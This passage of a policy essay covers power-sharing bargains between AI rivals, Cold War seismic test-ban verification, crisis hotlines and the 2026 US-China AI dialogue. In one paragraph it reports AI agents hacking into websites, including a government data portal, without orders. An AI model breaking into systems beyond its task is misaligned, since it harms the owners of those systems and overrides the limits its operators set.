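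Most people, though, are risk-averse about something this important. Going from nothing to a fifth of the power matters more to them than going from four fifths to everything. Valuing a share of power at its square root is a simple way to represent this:

$$\text{guaranteed share: } \sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45 \qquad\quad \text{gamble: } 0.2\times\sqrt{1} + 0.8\times\sqrt{0} = 0.2$$

The guaranteed share is worth more than twice as much as the gamble. The country should settle for anything above 4 per cent, because the square root of 0.04 is 0.2. By the same reasoning, its stronger rival, with an 80 per cent chance of winning, should settle for anything above 64 per cent. Their minimum demands add up to 68 per cent of the power, leaving 32 per cent for negotiators to divide.

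If the weaker side's chance of winning is *p*, the amount of power left to divide is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at one half, when the race is even. At a 2 per cent chance, less than 4 per cent of the power is left to bargain over, and nothing is left once everyone knows who will win. A leader who wants everything or nothing would refuse the bargain at any stage, although the dangers of the race itself might persuade some leaders who don't mind risk. If one race in ten ended in a catastrophe that left nobody in power, the two sides' gambles would together be worth only 90 per cent of what there was to share.

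The guaranteed share is still only a promise, which nobody can make the winner keep. Suppose the weaker country means to keep its own word, and puts the chance that the stronger one will do the same at *k*. It should sign only if

$$0.2\sqrt{0.2} + 0.8\,k\sqrt{0.2} > 0.2$$

which requires *k* to be above about 0.31. The stronger country needs more confidence, about 0.47, because it is relying on the weaker one to hand over four fifths of everything after an unexpected victory. With the starting estimate of 0.2 from the worked example, neither should sign. A country that intends to break its promise, on the other hand, should sign at any *k* above zero, since it still takes everything if it wins and may receive something if it loses. The signature is therefore not a costly signal, and each side learns nothing from seeing the other sign.

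Monitoring doesn't solve this. If one side secretly resumes training during a verified pause, the other can detect this and resume too. After a decisive victory, the loser's inspectors could report that the winner had broken its word, but the loser would have no training to resume.

Some researchers hope that AI itself will help rivals make binding commitments. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in the Forethought paper, say that some valuable deals fail today because a party cannot bind itself even when it would like to, and they expect future technology for enforcing treaties to make some of these deals possible. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, mention AI-assisted languages for writing contracts that commit the parties. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably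 feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A winner would find it much harder to cheat if its own superintelligence refused to help it break the agreement.

Both sides would have to install that refusal before either had won, and each would need to check that the other was running the agreed system. They could also avoid relying on a single large promise at the end by gradually exchanging shares in their AI companies or placing chips on each other's territory. A country that planned to take everything later would lose something with each transfer, so each would be a signal of the kind Kydd describes. Trust could then grow along with the stakes, but only if the transfers began while both countries still thought they might lose.

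## Soviet and American scientists and the verification of nuclear tests

Rival governments can learn about each other through unofficial talks between people who are close to them but do not formally represent them. American and Soviet scientists held such talks, in one form or another, from 1957 until the end of the Cold War. In 1986 the talks led to the placement of American seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site, while the two governments could not agree on how to verify a test ban. Historians still disagree about whether the scientists changed Soviet policy or only watched closely as Mikhail Gorbachev changed it.

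### Pugwash and the inspection dispute

The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat founded the Pugwash conferences during a public outcry over fallout from nuclear tests. The conferences were named after the Canadian village that hosted the first one, in July 1957. Scientists were supposed to attend as individuals, not as national representatives. However, according to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, the Chinese government controlled its delegation, and in the early 1960s the US State Department forbade some government advisers to pursue separate contacts with Soviet scientists at the conferences. American participants still kept in touch with the White House, partly to show their foreign counterparts that they were worth talking to.

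The Americans also worked hard to persuade their Soviet colleagues to support limits on missile defences, which could weaken the threat of retaliation that deterred both sides from attacking. Jeremy Stone, a mathematician who later ran the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), flew to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel (2013) thinks these discussions helped lay the foundation for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

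Governments had more trouble with a ban on nuclear tests. Distant seismometers could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. President Kennedy, under pressure from his military chiefs, insisted on at least five or six visits a year (von Hippel and Kurokawa, *Citizen Scientist*, 2019). Nikita Khrushchev, under pressure from his own hardliners, would accept no more than two or three. American opponents of a ban also claimed that the Soviet Union could muffle a test by a factor of 300 by exploding the bomb in a huge cavern. A 30-kiloton explosion, twice the size of the Hiroshima bomb, would then have looked roughly like one of 100 tons. The treaty of 1963 therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

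### The agreement of 1986

Official talks on a complete ban resumed in the 1970s, but President Carter broke them off after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and Ronald Reagan did not restart them. In March 1983, Reagan announced a plan for missile defence in space. In response, Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, formed a committee of Soviet scientists, which sent an open letter asking American scientists whether they still opposed missile defences. Stone and von Hippel, then chairman of the FAS, replied that they did, and Velikhov's committee invited them to Moscow that November. In Hughes's *Frank von Hippel Oral History*, von Hippel recalls that Velikhov met them at the airport wearing a Princeton tie.

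Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and stopped Soviet nuclear tests that August. The Reagan administration refused to join the moratorium and suggested that the Soviets might be cheating with small tests in Kazakhstan. In October, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov told von Hippel that outsiders might be able to check, and von Hippel spent the following months looking for people to do it.

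He found three candidates. Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international association of legislators, could not for political reasons monitor a moratorium that the United States had not joined. Jack Evernden was a senior seismologist at the US Geological Survey, a government agency that could not take part without the government's permission. That left Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private environmental group with no seismologists for the job. An organiser from the legislators' association found the seismologist Charles Archambeau, who helped recruit a field team from universities.

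On 22 May 1986, Cochran presented his plan in Moscow for the two sides to jointly run stations around the main test sites in Kazakhstan and Nevada. Six days later, Velikhov signed an agreement with Adrian DeWind, the NRDC's chairman. *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) reports that the NRDC raised about a million dollars in three weeks and obtained an export licence in just over a week. DeWind's contacts in the Reagan administration helped. The first station went up at Karkaralinsk on 9 July, six weeks after the signing, and there were three by the end of August.

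The people behind the project had not known each other for long. Velikhov and von Hippel had met two and a half years earlier. Cochran seems to have begun working with Velikhov only at the May workshop, and most of the American seismologists joined after it. Stone had had contacts in Moscow for nearly twenty years, but he did not run the project.

It is hard to establish how firmly the Soviet leadership supported the project. Velikhov later told von Hippel that hardliners in the Politburo, the top decision-making body, had strongly opposed letting foreigners in, and that Gorbachev then suggested dropping the plan. Velikhov said he answered, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." This account does not fit well with a resolution by the Communist Party's Central Committee, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (CPSU CC, 1986). On 9 July, the day the first station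 went up, the committee approved the project, put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and told the propaganda department to publicise it. The committee relied on a memo of 25 June, written before the Americans arrived, from a group that included the ministers for foreign affairs, defence and nuclear weapons production. Velikhov may have embellished the story over the years, or the quarrel may have come before the memo.

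### What the stations measured

The seismometers recorded ground motion, including at higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally studied. Explosions release a larger share of their energy at those frequencies than earthquakes do. In July 1986, von Hippel showed Gorbachev a recording made by a Norwegian array in 1979. In the usual frequency band, an earthquake in the Aleutian Islands hid all other signals. When the analysts kept only the higher frequencies, the earthquake faded and a half-kiloton Soviet test stood out.

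High-frequency seismic waves weaken with distance, so stations near the test site could pick up smaller explosions if the ground there was quiet and carried the waves well. The teams measured both conditions. They also drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep to shield the best instruments from surface noise. Cochran cites an estimate that 40 such stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on tests above one kiloton even if the tester tried to muffle the explosions in caverns. The early data were consistent with the assumptions behind that estimate.

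The stations could also help settle an argument about a treaty that already existed. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, and the Reagan administration claimed that the Soviets had broken it. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from their seismic magnitude, using a relation of the form

$$m = a + b\,\log_{10} Y$$

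where *m* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* and *b* are constants that analysts fit to tests of known yield. The rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of a wave's energy than the rock beneath Kazakhstan, so a test of the same size looks bigger if it happens in Kazakhstan. If an analyst applies Nevada's value of *a* to a Soviet test and does not correct for a magnitude difference of *d*, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of

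$$10^{\,d/b}$$

If *d* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.75, for example, that factor is about 2.5, so a legal 100-kiloton test looks like an illegal 250-kiloton one.

The new stations could measure the difference. A seismic wave loses the same amount of energy in either direction between Nevada and Kazakhstan, and the US government knew the yields of its own tests. Recordings made in Kazakhstan of American tests would therefore show how much to correct the yield estimates for Soviet tests. Cochran reported in 1987 that the preliminary data were consistent with Soviet compliance. He was involved in the dispute, but other seismologists had already raised their estimates of the correction.

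The stations never had a chance to record a Soviet test, and none of this required them to. The Soviets carried out no tests in the first seven months. When they resumed testing in February 1987, an official flew to each station a few days before every explosion and sealed the instruments. Because travel between the sites was slow, the stations were out of action about half the time. But the sealing meant that the NRDC knew about each test in advance, which no American organisation had before.

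The stations' presence mattered more than their data. In the early 1960s, negotiators had failed to agree on a handful of short visits a year, and now foreigners were living in trailers near the main test site. The invitation was also a credible signal, since a government planning secret tests there would not have wanted seismometers around the site. Each month without a test counted as a clean round, as in the trust-updating example, and the Soviet military had some reason to cheat because the United States was still testing.

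Representative Edward Markey held up the first seismogram in the House chamber, and in August 1986 the House passed a measure that would have stopped American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviets stopped theirs. The Senate took another six years to support a halt. In October 1992, President George H. W. Bush signed a law that halted American testing and required negotiations on a complete ban. The resulting 1996 treaty has still not entered into force, but *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998.

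### From a private project to a ratified treaty

The Reagan administration preferred a different method of checking tests, CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from one end, and instruments measure how fast it shortens to estimate the yield. For large tests, the measurement has to take place within a few tens of metres of the explosion, which is much more intrusive than a seismometer 200 kilometres away. Soviet experts objected that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two without good knowledge of the surrounding rock and the position of the equipment.

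The two methods served different policies. CORRTEX worked poorly on small explosions, so it could support the 150-kiloton limit but not a complete ban. The NRDC and Velikhov wanted such a ban, and Reagan opposed it. The administration used the Soviet seismologists' visas to press its case, barring them from the proposed Nevada sites unless they first watched a nuclear test and a CORRTEX demonstration. Their government refused this condition. In October, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that they were also kept away because they did not represent the Soviet government. The two teams chose the Nevada sites from slides, maps and rock samples while in California. The Soviet seismologists reached Nevada in 1988.

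That year the two governments held a Joint Verification Experiment of their own. The United States exploded a nuclear device at its Nevada test site on 17 August, and the Soviet Union exploded one at its test site in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each let the other's experts measure the explosion at close range. The American team used CORRTEX. In June 1990 the governments signed a new verification protocol that allowed on-site measurements and seismic recording in the testing country. The threshold treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed.

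This sequence is weaker evidence for the scientists' influence than it appears. Reagan had invited Soviet experts to a CORRTEX demonstration in the spring of 1986, before the NRDC signed anything, and the 1988 experiment largely followed his plan. The resulting treaty was the one the administration preferred. The private project probably made it easier for Soviet officials to accept American technicians near Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, but nobody has shown that the official experiment depended on it. The private project's effect on Congress is much easier to trace.

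### Did the scientists change Soviet policy?

*Unarmed Forces*, by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, makes the fullest case that the scientists influenced Soviet policy. It draws on the archives of the Soviet Academy, the Central Committee and the foreign ministry, and follows networks of scientists, doctors and peace researchers from Khrushchev to Gorbachev. In a review of the book, the physician Herbert Abrams (2001) concludes that the 1985 moratorium came at least partly from these networks, and not from creative thinking in the defence and foreign ministries. Participants' memoirs agree, but participants are likely to credit their own work.

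Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, give the rival explanation. Soviet economic growth had slowed since 1960 and fell sharply from the mid-1970s. In the ten years before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy. Gorbachev wrote that 20 of the 25 billion roubles spent on science went to military research. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the Soviet Union could no longer afford the Cold War, and that new ideas about security caught on because they suited a country that had to retreat.

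Brooks and Wohlforth test this by looking at hardliners, who saw the same economic figures as Gorbachev but had little sympathy for his ideas. If ideas were decisive, the hardliners should have fought the retreat, but most did not. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, who joined the attempted coup against Gorbachev in 1991, still said years later that the country had lacked the power to go on opposing the West. The historian Robert English objected that the argument neglects the reformers around Gorbachev. In the exchange published as English's *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence*, Brooks and Wohlforth replied that he had misunderstood their research design.

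Their argument is about the overall retreat, and they accept that ideas may explain narrower decisions. The decision to allow the seismic stations was very narrow. Economic trouble gave Gorbachev a reason to want an arms agreement, but not a reason to admit American seismologists before he had one. The stations didn't save money either, since the Soviet side paid for buildings, boreholes and power lines. Soviet testing resumed in 1987, although the economy was no healthier.

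Timing doesn't settle the dispute. According to the economic explanation, which Trachtenberg sets out in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, Soviet leaders began to agonise over economic decline in the early 1980s, just when Velikhov's committee began inviting Americans. Three other kinds of evidence could better distinguish between the explanations.

Dated drafts from the Soviet ministries would show where the idea of foreign monitors came from. A plan for monitors written before the Copenhagen conference would suggest that Velikhov was carrying out policy and that the Americans were useful mainly as invited visitors. The moratorium can be explained without the influence of foreign scientists, because Khrushchev had already declared one in 1958.

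Politburo minutes would make it possible to apply Brooks and Wohlforth's own test. If officials who accepted the economic case for retreat still opposed the stations, the economy cannot fully explain why the stations were approved. In Velikhov's story, hardliners did oppose them, but the story is second-hand, and the defence minister's name is on the memo that led to approval.

Historians could also compare nuclear testing with arms issues on which Gorbachev faced the same budget limits but had no foreign scientists to consult. If he offered equally intrusive verification on those issues at about the same time, the scientists probably made little difference.

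Between November 1983 and March 1985, the scientists had much the same contacts and ideas as later, but Soviet testing policy did not visibly change. Gorbachev's rise was evidently necessary. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, writes that after 1989 outsiders could promote their policies in Moscow more freely but were less successful in getting anyone to implement them. In a centralised state, a few advisers with influence over the leader could accomplish a great deal, but only while the leader could still make the state obey. The evidence suggests that the scientists did not make the Soviet Union want to end the arms race, but that without them American seismologists would probably not have been in Kazakhstan in July 1986.

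### What lasted, and what the participants could tell

The ties partly survived the hostility after 1979, which made it easier to start again. When Velikhov's committee wrote to American scientists in 1983, its members remembered the arguments about missile defence from before 1972, and the FAS still had Stone, who had made some of them. Senior American scientists had also recently formed a committee at their National Academy to talk to foreign counterparts. But the relationship that produced the seismic agreement was new. Velikhov and von Hippel built it during some of the worst years of the Cold War, and it was less than three years old when it was needed.

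The relationship later helped with problems that nobody had in mind in 1983. In 1989, Velikhov and Cochran arranged for American and Soviet scientists to test radiation detectors on a nuclear-armed Soviet cruiser. At a later workshop, in October 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, the American physicist Thomas Neff suggested to a Soviet nuclear official that the uranium in surplus warheads could become reactor fuel. The deal that followed used up 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, and supplied about half the fuel for American reactors for two decades.

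Before 1985, the Americans had few signs that any of this would matter. The Soviet scientists answered letters, issued invitations and were good company, but the Americans could not tell whether anyone in power listened to them. "We hoped they were influential but we didn't know," von Hippel says in Von Hippel and Kurokawa's account. He had never heard of Gorbachev. The Americans learned only after Gorbachev took over that Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, another member of the committee, were advising him.

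Insiders had trouble too. In 1972, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group wrote a report trying to justify its fifteen years of activity to the government, which was still funding it. The Soviets also sometimes misjudged their guests. Von Hippel suspects that he got to address Gorbachev because his title, chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, made him sound like the head of all American scientists, though the federation had only a few thousand members.

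In February 1987, von Hippel and Stone visited the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had recently returned from internal exile, and discussed why the Soviet Union should accept deep cuts in nuclear weapons without waiting for limits on American missile defences. The KGB had bugged the flat and sent Gorbachev a transcript, in which someone, presumably Gorbachev, underlined passages about the balance of forces. Von Hippel found out when Evangelista sent him a copy after the Soviet Union had collapsed, long after the feedback could have been useful.

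### What an AI could have supplied

A capable AI could have done much of the technical work faster, such as separating explosions from earthquakes, estimating how many stations a ban would need and working out the correction for Soviet yields. During the same conversation in his flat, Sakharov said that calculating how many weapons were enough for deterrence would take "thousands of staff, with computers". An AI advisor might well replace all of them. It could also have suggested foreign monitors to Gorbachev, since the idea was not especially difficult. One contributor to the programme of iCHSTM (2013), a congress of historians of science, observes that the geophysics was hardly "brain-taxing" and that academics were already discussing it.

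The data still had to come from instruments in Kazakhstan, and somebody had to persuade the Soviet government to allow them. The search for a partner shows that this depended little on expertise. Evernden knew more about seismology than anyone at the NRDC, but he couldn't go because he worked for the US government. The NRDC could go because it was American, private and able to act without Reagan's agreement. An AI system that belonged to the US government would have had the same problem as Evernden, and a Soviet one could not have reassured Congress.

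An AI might have done more as a broker. Von Hippel took about seven months to go from the Copenhagen conversation to a workshop with suitable partners, and software with data on every seismologist's publications, employer and politics could have given him a list of candidates in an afternoon. The people on it would still have had to decide whether Velikhov was worth a trip to Moscow. One of the San Diego seismologists who agreed to go told the Los Angeles Times, in *Seismology Experts*, that he strongly suspected the Soviets had motives other than science, but he expected to do valuable experiments anyway.

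## Crisis lines between rivals, from the Moscow hotline to the US-China AI channel

The Soviet and American scientists who negotiated over seismic stations had months to exchange letters, but governments in a crisis may have only hours. Some rivals have therefore set up crisis lines. Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963, and Washington and Beijing since 1998. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to add a channel for incidents involving AI. Soviet leaders used the Moscow line repeatedly during a war, but Chinese officials have left American calls unanswered in several emergencies.

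### The line between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev often travelled too slowly to keep up with events. On 26 October, Khrushchev sent a long letter suggesting that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. It took about half a day to reach Washington in full. Before Kennedy answered, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter, which also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that a Western Union messenger collected his coded cables by bicycle, and that the embassy could only hope he didn't stop on the way.

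The two leaders also had private go-betweens. For more than a year, the Soviet intelligence officer Georgi Bolshakov had carried messages between Khrushchev and the president's brother Robert. In October 1962 he was still passing on false assurances that the Soviet Union was sending Cuba only defensive weapons, though he may well have believed them. Once the Americans had photographs of the missiles, Bolshakov was of little further use to them. Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin instead on the evening of 27 October, and they discussed the terms that ended the crisis.

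In June 1963, American and Soviet negotiators signed a memorandum on a direct line, which opened on 30 August. It carried only text, although films usually show a red telephone. A cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier in reserve. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated, which gave leaders time to think and avoided slips by live interpreters. Machines at both ends encrypted the text with tapes of random characters that operators used once and then destroyed. Nobody can break such a cipher without the tape, and using it meant that neither country had to show the other its own secret codes.

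Operators tested the line every hour. The Americans sent passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain, and the Soviets sent Chekhov. The tests revealed breaks in the cable, which a Danish bulldozer once cut and a Finnish farmer ploughed up, but they could not show whether or how a leader would use the line in an emergency.

On 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to contact President Lyndon Johnson. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, later recalled learning that morning that the line ended at the Pentagon, and his staff had to connect it to the White House. Over the next six days, the two leaders exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and Johnson sent aircraft towards it from a carrier. He immediately told Kosygin their purpose,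 because American warplanes heading for the Egyptian coast could easily have looked like an intervention.

Two days later, Kosygin used the same line to threaten that the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions, including military" if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. Johnson's advisers asked Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador to Moscow, to check whether the translators had added the word "military", but it was in the Russian text. Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria and replied calmly that he was pressing Israel to stop. The fighting ended that evening.

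Kennedy and Khrushchev, who set up the line, had no part in this. Kennedy died within three months of its opening, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in October 1964. Johnson and Kosygin first met two weeks after the war, in Glassboro, New Jersey. They had used the line well without knowing each other, with help from people like Thompson, who had spent years in Moscow.

### Calls that Beijing did not answer

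The United States and China made two comparable arrangements in 1998: a telephone line between their leaders, and the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which committed their armed forces to regular talks about safety at sea and in the air. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the US government said was a mistake. For several days afterward, China's president, Jiang Zemin, refused to take Bill Clinton's call.

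On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where the Chinese authorities held them for eleven days. Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers personally, but Chinese officials did not answer or return American calls for hours. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, said it was sometimes hard to get the Chinese to pick up the phone when very difficult issues arose.

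The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed on a telephone link of their own in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, President Joe Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained that the hotlines had "just rung in an empty room for hours upon hours". On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States and that the Americans said was spying. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, promptly asked for a call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. As far as anyone knows, the equipment was working, but China's defence ministry declined the call. It explained a few days later that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

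Chinese officials may stay silent because they don't dare to speak until the top leadership has settled on a position, and the first reports from Hainan may have misled Beijing about what happened. Beijing may also have a strategic reason not to answer promptly. If a reliable line makes accidents less dangerous, American commanders can fly close to the Chinese coast at lower risk, and Beijing wants those flights to stop. Soviet leaders had less reason to think this way, because their own ships and bombers regularly operated close to American forces.

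Beijing has also withheld contact as a punishment. The maritime talks stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *США та Китай погодили порядок денний морських робочих груп на 2027 рік*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. They resumed in April 2024. Chinese officials cited American sanctions on Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, as an obstacle to his meeting Austin. Li's replacement as minister by Dong Jun helped to restore top-level contact, and Austin spoke to Dong by video.

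The Moscow line was still working when leaders needed it, and its successors still connect Washington and Moscow. Operators confirmed every hour that the machines worked, but only the 1967 war showed that both leaders would use them in a real crisis. The equipment for the lines to Beijing is also still in place, but the lines failed on several of the days when Washington most wanted them. American officials learned early that this could happen, when Jiang refused Clinton's call about a year after the leaders' line opened.

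AI could have removed much of the delay in 1962 by translating Khrushchev's letter in seconds, and in 2001 it might have worked out from radar tracks how the aircraft collided. It could not have made a Chinese official answer against orders. But the Moscow line is also evidence against the need to prepare early. The two governments built it in ten weeks, after surviving a crisis without it. Rivals could do the same after a first serious AI incident, provided they survive it.

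### From Ditchley to Lima

Chinese and Western scientists began talking to each other about AI safety before the US and Chinese governments did. In October 2023, they held the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened it with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Like the early Pugwash participants, the scientists spoke for themselves. They met again in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on red lines for AI systems, such as not copying themselves without human approval. In Venice that September, they proposed that national AI safety authorities commit to measures such as incident reporting and contingency plans. They held a fourth meeting in Shanghai in July 2025.

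Biden and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed on official talks on AI in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their access to the technology. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round followed before Biden left office.

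The clearest result of this period came on 16 November 2024 in Lima, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise required little of either government, because neither was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine, and they offered no way to verify it. Still, it gave the next American administration, which took office nine weeks later, wording that Xi had already accepted.

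### A dialogue and a channel for incidents

Official talks on AI restarted after Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The following week, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). According to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first session in September, during the eighth round of trade talks in New York.

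Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later, and each government published its own version of the agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the White House fact sheet of 25 September and the State Council's text of the following day. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due by November in the White House text and in November in the Chinese one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout.

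Neither passage defines an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would sit at each end of the channel. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* is a more detailed commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. A person close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that the two sides had very little time in September, so they planned to take up specific problems in November. The commentary suggests that the two governments should agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents they must report, how quickly they must do so, and what happens if they don't, and it warns that the channel must not remain a verbal promise.

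The most difficult messages may be about AI systems that cause damage without orders. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks online by themselves, hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, cited in The Straits Times, asked how Beijing or Washington could assure the other that a similar intrusion into sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. The government responsible would presumably start by denying intent, but this would offer little assurance because a real attacker would do the same.

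Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. Chinese officials detect an American AI system in a power company's network, and think an accident and an attack equally likely. If it was an accident, Washington would deny attacking in 95 per cent of cases. If it was an attack, Washington would deny it in 90 per cent. A denial therefore multiplies the odds of an accident by

$$\frac{0.95}{0.90} \approx 1.06$$

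and raises the estimate from 50 to 51 per cent. A better message would identify the servers that the agents were using and offer to shut them down while Chinese engineers watched the traffic stop. If Washington would send that message in 70 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of attacks, it multiplies the odds by seven and raises the estimate to 88 per cent. Johnson's message about the *Liberty* was similarly easy to check, because Soviet ships were following the American fleet.

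If no such message arrives, the same figures lower the estimate to 25 per cent. But Chinese officials can conclude this only if they know Washington normally sends one. When a government often ignores calls, the other side learns almost nothing from its silence. This is a good reason to practise on minor incidents, even though routine exchanges are not costly signals. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise recommend that Washington and Beijing make a habit of talking before an emergency.

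In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Accounts of the speech differ on whether the incident channel already existed. *美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解* (2026), from the Hong Kong news service etnet, reports that a mechanism for direct contact was already in place, while Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the two countries were still establishing it.

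Later events fit Sputnik's version better. A week later, the Straits Times still expected the leaders to bring the idea "closer to fruition" in Shenzhen, and by 26 November neither government had announced that the channel was open. The dialogue has met once, in September. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next session as due that month, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives its date as 27 November.

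### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on limits to military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that no *major* military operation should begin without a human being involved. The first version would apply to software that selects a single target, while the second might allow a general to approve a campaign and leave every later strike to machines.

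The public evidence for the agreement is an American official's television interview. The American broadcaster VOA found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the account by Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's report did not mention specific limits on military systems.

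| Agreement | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | In writing | In writing |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | In writing | In writing |
| Human involvement in military uses of AI, November 2026 | Bessent, on television | Human control of AI in general, with no specific military limits |

The Shenzhen understanding covers many more decisions than the Lima statement but is much less firm. Armies already use AI to sort drone images and assess threats, so a promise about military decisions in general could require them to change what they do, which may be why nobody wrote it down. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a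 Washington research organisation, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommended.

### What survived the change of administration

The officials who led the Geneva talks did not lead the new ones. Chhabra went to work for Anthropic after Biden left office, and Bessent, a former hedge fund manager, took charge for the Americans. China replaced a foreign ministry diplomat with the vice-premier who handles trade. The count of meetings also started again. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the September session the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. UDN dropped the qualification and called it the first, although the Geneva meeting came earlier.

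Xi is the exception, since he dealt with both Biden and Trump. The language of human control also reappeared, and Centrum.cz notes that Bessent's announcement closely resembles the Lima statement. Nobody has published evidence that the 2026 negotiators worked from the 2024 text, and the idea is obvious enough that they could have reached it themselves. The origin of the incident-reporting proposal is similarly uncertain. The scientists in Venice proposed incident reporting two years before the governments agreed on their channel, but by then the governments had many other reasons to want it.

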